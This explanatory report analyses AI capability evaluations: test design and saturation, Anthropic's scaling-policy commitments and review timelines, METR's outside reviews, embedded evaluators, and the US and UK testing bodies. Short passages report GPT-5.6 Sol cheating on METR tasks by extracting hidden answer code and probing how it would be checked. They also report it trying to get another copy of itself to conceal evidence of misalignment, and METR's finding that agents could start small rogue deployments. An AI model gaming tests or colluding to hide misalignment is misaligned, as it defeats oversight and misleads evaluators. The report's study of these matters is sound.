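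Testers need a definition of the danger before they can build a test for it. "AI might speed up AI research" is too vague because it doesn't specify how large a speed-up matters or how to measure it. Work on a definition stalls when people disagree about what worries them, or when the definition turns out to cover the wrong cases. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its definition of the novel biological weapons threat to whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. Changing the definition can also make a finished test irrelevant.

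Specialists then write the test's tasks, and engineers build the software that the model will work in. This took AISI five months for its simulated company network. Models now exploit mistakes in that software. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task. In another task, it hid code in its interim submissions that would reveal how METR was going to check its work. Testers who discover such cheating have to repair a test they thought was finished.

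The testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They might let the model reason in writing before it answers, or let it try many times and keep the best attempt. They can't be sure when they have finished, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that nobody has found how to draw it out.

Finally, someone has to decide which score counts as dangerous, and sometimes the score is in doubt. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. If a company had set its danger threshold at 40 hours, whether the model crossed it would depend only on the scoring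 rule. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied partly on other scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

### Anthropic's three-month interval

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from new tools and further training.

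About a year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported three shortfalls. *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026), from the policy archive ConductAtlas, preserves the wording. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including written reasoning and repeated attempts. In one area, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to provide the required safety margin. That margin, a factor of six in effective compute, was meant to give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level.

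The delay is the easiest of the three problems to notice and probably the least important. Three days is about 3% of the interval, and few models change much in that time. A test without proper elicitation can miss a dangerous ability even if it finishes on schedule. An outsider checking only the dates would have recorded one short delay. The two more serious problems belonged under "met in reduced form", and only Anthropic could have reported them.

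In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between scheduled rounds of testing from three months to six because frequent rounds left too little time for thorough ones. This was sensible if the extra time went into elicitation, since two weak tests can both miss what one good test would find. But it also doubled the longest time a new ability could go unnoticed between scheduled rounds. The rule requiring tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute offered some protection, but only for changes that showed up as more effective compute.

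### The missing tests for ASL-4

The same 2023 policy also set a deadline for designing tests. It sorted models by risk into AI Safety Levels, with the systems of the time at ASL-2 and riskier ones at ASL-3 and then ASL-4. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", which meant specifying the dangerous capabilities and the "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching them, before it trained ASL-3 models.

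In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a newsletter article published the same day, accused the company of abandoning its promise because its current policy contained no such tests for ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which redefined the levels as sets of safeguards instead of classes of model. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The company had tested Opus 4 against its higher thresholds before release and concluded that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards.

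The wording supports the critics on the main point, because the original promise covered both thresholds and tests, while Anthropic's reply covers only the thresholds. Anthropic had committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it developed models of the level below. The policy's changelog, which predates Opus 4, records the company's decision "not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" on that schedule. Anthropic instead promised to revisit its thresholds after reaching a new level, so the original promise counts as withdrawn.

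Anthropic disclosed the change in the changelog and in a marked-up copy of the policy, but the main version history on its website didn't explicitly mention it, so "quietly" is only partly accurate. Some of the confusion also came from the threshold labels, which even people who followed the policy closely mixed up. "AI R&D-4" required only ASL-3 security, while "AI R&D-5" required at least ASL-4.

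The practical effect of the withdrawal is less clear, since Anthropic did run tests on Opus 4. Defining tests in advance prevents anyone from adjusting the pass mark after seeing how a model performs. Without that, outsiders have to trust that the company would have chosen the same tests and interpreted them the same way if the results had been worse.

Even if the promise had stayed in force, Anthropic could have argued that it was not yet due. The company had activated the ASL-3 safeguards only as a precaution and had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the capability threshold that required them. The deadline for designing the next set of tests depended on a clear result from the current set, which Anthropic didn't have.

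### When models outgrow a test

A finished test can stop being useful as models improve. On a test with twenty tasks, a model that solves eight is clearly weaker than one that solves fifteen, but a model that solves all twenty gets the same score as a much stronger successor. Researchers call such a test saturated. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of future models on suitably hard tests, because those tests don't exist yet.

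When a model saturates a safety test, as with Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge, the developer can no longer use the test to argue that the risk is low, but the result doesn't show that the risk is high. Safety capacity can therefore shrink even if nobody leaves the testing team and every test still runs.

Anthropic's first periodic *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated AI research "very low". The company said it hoped to develop new methods, "especially as current methods saturate", but gave no date for them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had already saturated most of the tests of autonomy, so the rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR judged that the report did not adequately support the rating. It criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and noted earlier research showing how hard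 it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

By the August report, Anthropic was less sure of its own assessment. It said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). The private version was more doubtful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two and that the company found it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators, but no available method was precise enough to distinguish that from 2.

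In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

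Anthropic still had some measures on which its models had not reached the top score. One estimates how well a model could substitute for the company's own researchers. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Anthropic's public model Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on this measure, and an unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8%. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Two working measures can thus lead to quite different impressions of the same model, and a company that can no longer rely on its other tests has few ways to tell which impression is right.

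Staff surveys are a poor replacement for tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Individual productivity can rise much faster than a company's progress, because experiments still need time and computing power. People also misjudge how much a tool helps them, and a poll can't separate the two effects.

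### How a backlog grows

A testing team can finish every job on schedule and still fall further behind. Suppose one team needs six weeks for a full evaluation, and its company produces a new model every four weeks. In twelve weeks the team completes two evaluations while three models arrive, so the backlog grows by one model every twelve weeks. If the team tests the models in order, each one waits two weeks longer for its result than the one before:

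| Model | Arrives | Evaluation finished | Time from arrival to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Start of week 1 | End of week 6 | 6 weeks |
| 4th | After 12 weeks | After 24 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 7th | After 24 weeks | After 42 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 13th | After 48 weeks | After 78 weeks | 30 weeks |

At the end of the first year, the team has finished eight evaluations and has five left. The result for the 13th model comes seven months after the model arrives, and by then the company has built several newer ones. Few companies would wait that long. Most would skip some models, hire a second team or shorten the tests before a launch. A rule that sets a maximum age for results would expose the problem early, but a rule that only requires six weeks of testing for each model would not.

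The four-week pace is invented, but the real pace is close to it. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, in addition to the models it released. The August risk report covered events up to 15 July, and METR published its review of the automated research section on 5 November, 113 days after that cutoff. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models, so the public was reading an outside review of systems that were no longer the company's latest.

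METR's main project in that time was a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not a single report. The study took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It looked at trends across many models, so it didn't need repeating for each one, but it shows how much work a well-informed answer can take, even with extensive help from the company.

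### What faster progress does to a year-old plan

That study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

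To see the effect on planning, imagine a team that began work on a test in November 2025, to deliver it in November 2026. The team made the test hard enough to challenge two years' worth of new models at the pace it was used to, and so expected a year of use after delivery. The faster models improve, the less of that year remains:

| Pace compared with the plan | Models outgrow the test after | Useful life after delivery |
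|---|---|---|
| As planned | 24 months | 12 months |
| 1.3 times | 18.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | None |
| 3 times | 8 months | None; outgrown 4 months before delivery |

If models improve at twice the expected pace, the team delivers the test exactly on time, but the company gains no useful capacity because the latest models already saturate it. A team that planned in late 2025 from the trend visible then would have made a reasonable forecast and would still need to start again.

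Fixed intervals between tests lose value in the same way. Anthropic chose a six-month interval in October 2024, and it now publishes risk reports every three to six months. If its models improve twice as fast as they did then, a six-month gap covers about a year of progress at the old rate. To keep the same amount of progress between checks, Anthropic would have to return to a three-month interval, which it abandoned because three months left too little time for thorough work.

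These calculations apply the estimate more widely than METR did. Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and an ability such as helping a novice to make a weapon could improve more slowly or more suddenly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of analysis, and was 1.4 times when the analysis included all developers' models. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Another is that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

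Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Even the lower figure of 1.4 would cut the hypothetical test's useful life from twelve months to about five, so the case for planning with a wide margin doesn't depend on the exact number.

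### Reusing and automating tests

The backlog example is too strict in assuming that every model needs a full evaluation. Many new models are smaller or cheaper than a related model that the company has already tested. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, its *System Card* (2026) noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risks the company had already assessed. A year earlier, Anthropic had written a sabotage risk assessment for Opus 4 and 4.1 that was also meant to apply to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

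Reuse can save a lot of time. If half the invented company's models needed only a two-week comparison with an earlier model, the average evaluation would take four weeks and the backlog would stop growing. The time saved could go to the models that are actually new.

However, comparison works best for the models that matter least, because a model that is clearly stronger than anything before it falls outside the scope of earlier assessments and needs the full six weeks. A measure of overall capability can also miss a large change in one ability. Model 2's general index showed about a month of progress, so someone relying on it might have approved a short comparison, but the model's score for substituting for researchers was 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5's. A company that reuses results should at least rerun the tests for each dangerous ability, which it can't do if those tests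 are saturated.

Automation helps most with running tests. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at large scale in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it, according to its June 2026 progress report. The hypothetical team takes six weeks to test a model, so it would have to save two weeks to keep up with a new model every four weeks. That is plausible if it spends three weeks running tasks and marking answers. If those jobs take only one week and the rest goes on elicitation and debating what the results mean, automating them completely would still leave the team a week short for each model.

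AI could also shorten those other stages by writing new tasks or searching for better prompts. AI is probably behind most of the acceleration at Anthropic, so testers with the same models could speed up too. There is some sign that the company is using AI this way. In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Those figures cover all safety research, so they don't show how much went to testing.

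It is hard to know when to trust automated test results. Anthropic describes automated evaluations such as Petri, its tool for testing models for misaligned behaviour, as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". A model that grades another model's work may share that model's blind spots or cooperate with it. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. People therefore still have to check a sample of the automated results.

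A response that takes less work is to publish smaller updates between thorough reviews. The International AI Safety Report was originally annual, but its leaders added interim updates in October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, as they explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A developer could do the same with its risk reports by rerunning a few sensitive tests each month and starting a full evaluation early if the scores jump. This would catch sudden changes sooner, as long as the company builds harder versions of those tests before its models can pass them all.

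## Outside evaluators and the time they need

Outside evaluators face the same problems as a company's own testers, and they also need the company's cooperation at almost every stage. The company can delay an assessment just by taking weeks to sign a contract or answer a question.

### Who controls the clock

| Step | What happens | Who can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The two sides agree on scope and rights | Either side |
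| Confidentiality terms | They decide who may see what, and who may talk about it | Mostly the developer |
| Access | The developer opens up models, documents and staff | The developer |
| Testing and questions | The evaluator runs tests and checks the developer's claims | The evaluator, while waiting for answers |
| Publication review | The developer looks for confidential material | The developer |
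| Publication | The evaluator releases the report | The evaluator, unless the developer has a veto |

Anthropic controlled about 14 of the 29 days that METR's review of its sabotage risk report took. In the report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. According to METR (2026), Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026. METR took 14 days to write its first review and asked for more information on over two dozen points. Anthropic spent six days revising its report, and METR updated its review in one day. The review came out eight days later, on 12 March, after Anthropic had checked it for sensitive information. Anthropic also controlled how quickly METR got its answers.

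Access to staff can be slow even when a company is willing. In its first review of this kind, in 2025, METR gave Anthropic a written checklist of assumptions to confirm. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished the review.

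METR's follow-up questions took time, but they led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that it put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model under such pressure may learn to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A reviewer with a tight deadline might have accepted the first answer.

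### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied a similar process to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust.

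METR needed money and contracts before starting the exercise. In November 2025, it was still seeking funding for all three of its main areas of work, including risk assessment (METR, 2025). The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure the exercise and negotiate the agreements. The dates below exclude any time spent on funding and contracts before mid-February.

The assessment window ran for 28 days, from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, had the companies approve what non-public information it could disclose, and wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. The public report came out on 19 May, according to the links in METR's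 *Progress Report* (2026), 64 days after the window closed and 92 days after it opened.

The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

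Each company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers of the report can't tell whether a fifth company joined the four and then dropped out. An on-time rate that omits withdrawn promises has the same problem. The right to leave also gave each company more leverage in any dispute over a redaction. However, METR was asking four competitors to join a process with no established template, and they might have refused without that right.

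METR says its pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that its need for good working relationships influenced both the design and smaller decisions. For example, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

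METR assessed companies instead of individual models, and no product launch depended on the result. This protected METR from pressure to finish before a release date, but also gave the companies little commercial reason to hurry. METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months, so readers can't rely on the May conclusion in December.

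### How long reviews take

METR has also reviewed a series of Anthropic's own risk assessments. The dates come from the reviews and from METR's list of publications, *Updates*. For the two August reviews, the count starts on 14 August, the date The Next Web gives for the publication of Anthropic's report.

| Anthropic's report | Count starts | Review published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Draft shared, 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 |
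| Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | Draft shared, 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
| February risk report, automated research | Private evidence shared, 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 63 |
| August risk report, misalignment | Report published, 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 |
| August risk report, automated research | Report published, 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out on the same day as METR's review of it. Readers had the outside opinion alongside the company's case from the start, but the case was already old because it relied largely on evidence up to 20 August. In August 2026 Anthropic published first, so the public got the company's account sooner but waited more than two months for METR's.

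For the February report, METR took 19 days to send Anthropic a list of disagreements and another 20 to share a full draft. The two sides then exchanged comments for 13 days, and the review was published 11 days after METR submitted its final versions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes two problems with Anthropic's employee survey that the extra time allowed METR to find. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed Opus 4.6 met the danger threshold, but private correspondence revealed that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR also learned that the lowest probability respondents could choose was "less than 50%", which is a poor basis for calling a risk very low.

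A late review can draw on evidence that did not exist when the company wrote its report. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. In March, METR (2026) had also said it was more confident about sabotage risk because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to decide before a release can't use this kind of evidence, so even a fast version of these reviews couldn't simply replace a test before launch.

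### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, can decide that the redactions are that heavy.

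The first condition may now be met. In early November, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interpreted the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic also said it had met the threshold, but it based that statement on what it expected from future models, so it could still argue that no current model qualifies. The question will matter by mid-February 2027, when the policy's six-month limit requires the next risk report.

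When a review is compulsory, Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. Of the three METR reviews with a known starting date, only the one on Opus 4.6 took 30 days or less. Those reviews followed earlier or less formal arrangements, so they didn't break the rule, but they suggest that 30 days is too short for many reports.

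Anthropic also hopes that outside reviewers will eventually finish before the board starts its own review. This would be hard to reconcile with its rule that a risk report must describe the situation as it stood no more than 30 days before publication, since a 63-day review would take more than twice that long. Anthropic would have to relax the limit or let reviewers start while its staff are still gathering evidence.

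Reviewers get generous access. At least one must see each section, with only legally necessary redactions. They may criticise Anthropic freely as long as they protect confidential information. They need experience with tests of dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies.

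Since Anthropic updated the policy on 29 April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers and can request a review even when the policy doesn't require one. It did not request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway, but a request from the Trust would have obliged Anthropic to follow the full procedure, including asking for comments within 30 days.

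### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who already work inside a company can avoid some of the waiting. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This pledge is weaker than Amodei's because the evaluator could work entirely from outside. Google and Meta had arguably done this already by joining METR's pilot. News reports mention no deadline for any of these pledges, so there is no date against which to measure delays.

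Anthropic moved quickly after Amodei's pledge, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator by early October. On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, it announced that six METR researchers had employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their publications. It can require them to remove information only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

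METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish. A company could call evaluators in any of these tiers "independent", so the publication terms matter more than the label.

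The new arrangement sacrifices some efficiency. The six researchers work in isolation even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This protects secrets, but those colleagues may have to ask for information that the embedded team already has. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for example, was a separate project that began well before the pledge, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat.

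OpenAI said in October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). That month it also dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators such as METR, but OpenAI disputes this.

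Anthropic's policy proposal on embedded evaluators is due on 15 December. Its own evaluators will have been at work for about two months by then, so Anthropic should have some experience to draw on, but perhaps not a completed assessment.

### Few evaluators, and who pays them

Only a handful of small groups do this work, apart from government institutes and auditors who check companies' promises rather than their models. CNBC names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and most such groups are nonprofits. Many of the assessments described here depend on METR alone. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, it published five works on Anthropic or OpenAI: a test of a new model before release, two reviews of risk report sections, a study of OpenAI's monitoring and the study of research speed. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord wanted a team like the one at Anthropic,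 they would need 36 evaluators with rare skills. The companies' own safety teams are trying to hire similar people.

METR has enough money for now. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and donations have helped it hire more researchers. METR says AI companies also give it access to their models and tokens, the credits for running them. But the field as a whole has no settled source of income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and that nobody has worked out who will pay.

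Anthropic itself pays for Accenture's evaluation work. The two companies also run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture has many other clients, so it could afford to lose Anthropic's evaluation fees more easily than a small nonprofit could. But a harsh report might damage a product that Accenture helps to sell. Anthropic's standard for reviewers of its risk reports rules out a financial interest in the company, and by that standard Accenture looks like a doubtful choice.

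An evaluator funded by donations avoids the problem of fees, but it still needs the company's permission. A commenter under METR's summary of the pilot argues that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims, which supports this. Still, METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. It called the evidence in the February risk report inadequate while Anthropic could still have vetoed the review. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

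The terms have improved since then. Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's work, which makes it harder for the company to suppress a critical report. But it can still decline to renew the arrangement, because no law requires it to let evaluators in. Even when evaluators are free to publish a conclusion, readers may not be able to check it. In METR's study of research speed, for example, Anthropic redacted some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions about risk.

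## Government testing bodies and their deadlines

Governments could end this dependence on companies' permission by legally requiring developers to hand over their models for testing. The United States and the United Kingdom each have an institute that tests frontier models, but neither can require developers to provide them. The European Union has given its regulator that power, although much of the related work has run late.

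### The American and British institutes

The United States and the United Kingdom both announced their institutes in November 2023, and both institutes have since changed names. The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by late October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, keeping the initials AISI.

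| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | About £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK's | More than 100 technical staff |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Source of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Public reports on models | Stopped in June 2026 | Continuing |

Estimates of the funding gap between the British and American testing bodies differ because they count the American money differently. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in a publication on AI policy, gives the UK institute almost six times the funding of the US centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. At $1.33 to the pound, the UK institute's £66 million is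 about $88 million, which is 5.9 times an American budget of $15 million and 8.8 times one of $10 million. The higher American figure includes half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years. A temporary loan is a poor basis for permanent jobs, so the $10 million figure better indicates how many people the centre can keep.

Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, which probably has a few dozen. Its staff are well regarded, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research on OpenAI's models.

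Both institutes depend on what companies choose to share and when. Google, for example, gave the UK institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after release. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' published reports listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from the US centre. The UK institute may have found more because it has a larger staff. But developers decide what goes into these reports, and the US centre may have delivered its findings privately.

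The US government can still block a model by other means. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of Mythos and Fable. The US centre seems to have tested the model days earlier. But Transformer reported that the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders, and that the tests had little influence on it.

### The US centre in 2026

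Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April. The White House removed him after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had worked in the Energy Department during Donald Trump's first term, replaced him the same month.

In May the centre announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI security, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Trump was due to sign the order that month but postponed it hours before the signing. He said he didn't like parts of it and worried that it would hurt American companies competing with China, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.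 The draft would have let the government study a new model for 90 days before its public release.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that the final version cut the 90 days to 30. Those 30 days end when the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so testers may have more than 30 days before the public release.

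About a week later, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. The centre kept testing in private. The Hindustan Times report describes a rivalry over who should do the testing. The order gives the main roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It doesn't name the centre and only requires those agencies to consult its parent, NIST. Some officials complained that the order had handed the centre's existing work to a new group.

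The House Science Committee, by contrast, advanced a bill on 25 June to put the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. If enacted, the bill would prevent a president from abolishing the centre without Congress, though a director could still leave. It authorises $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, whereas an earlier draft of a broader bill had proposed $100 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million separately.

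Fall resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the office above the centre, became acting director, and the department didn't say when it would appoint a permanent one (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*). On 8 November ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent head and still wasn't publishing. Two former officials also said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings the industry dislikes, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and money.

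The halt on publishing lasts until the order is implemented, but nobody has defined when the order counts as implemented. The halt therefore has no end date and cannot be overdue. It was still in place 99 days after the order's last dated task fell due on 1 August.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging how risky models are in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other testers can use a benchmark, but it doesn't include the centre's findings about particular models.

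### The deadlines in the executive order

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 30 or 60 days for eight tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists these deadlines as 2 July and 1 August.

| Task | Due | Public evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | 2 July | None found | Unknown |
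| Prioritise the defence of the Department of War's systems | 2 July | None found | Unknown |
| Issue directives and guidance on protecting civilian agencies, expanding AI defences and sharing tools | 2 July | Directive of 10 June | Met, at least in part |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | 2 July | Announcement of 14 July | Up to 12 days late |
| Decide whether existing grants can pay for AI that detects vulnerabilities | 2 July | None found | Unknown |
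| Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | 1 August | None found | Unknown |
| Develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold for "covered" models | 1 August | None found | Unknown |
| Design a voluntary framework for testing models before release | 1 August | An unnamed official's word | Reported as met |

The government met one of eight deadlines (13%) if only the directive counts as on time, and seven (88%) if the framework and every task without evidence also count. This range comes mostly from missing evidence, unlike the range for Anthropic's roadmap.

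More openness would hardly help for the first two tasks. The order requires officials to prioritise cyber defence "by taking appropriate and expeditious action", and almost any activity in the first 30 days would satisfy that.

CISA (2026) produced the quickest result, announcing its directive eight days after Trump signed the order and 22 days before the deadline. The directive requires federal agencies to fix the most dangerous vulnerabilities quickly and lets them leave the others for later. CISA had probably written most of it before the order existed, since it updates two older directives. It covers the first part of the task but does not clearly cover the other two, which were to expand AI defences and to help local authorities and small hospitals get security tools.

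The clearinghouse collects reports of software flaws, checks them and coordinates repairs. The signed order allowed 30 days to set it up, down from 90 in an earlier draft, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate committee (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)). He said this was the only change from the draft, which conflicts with reports that the testing window had also shrunk.

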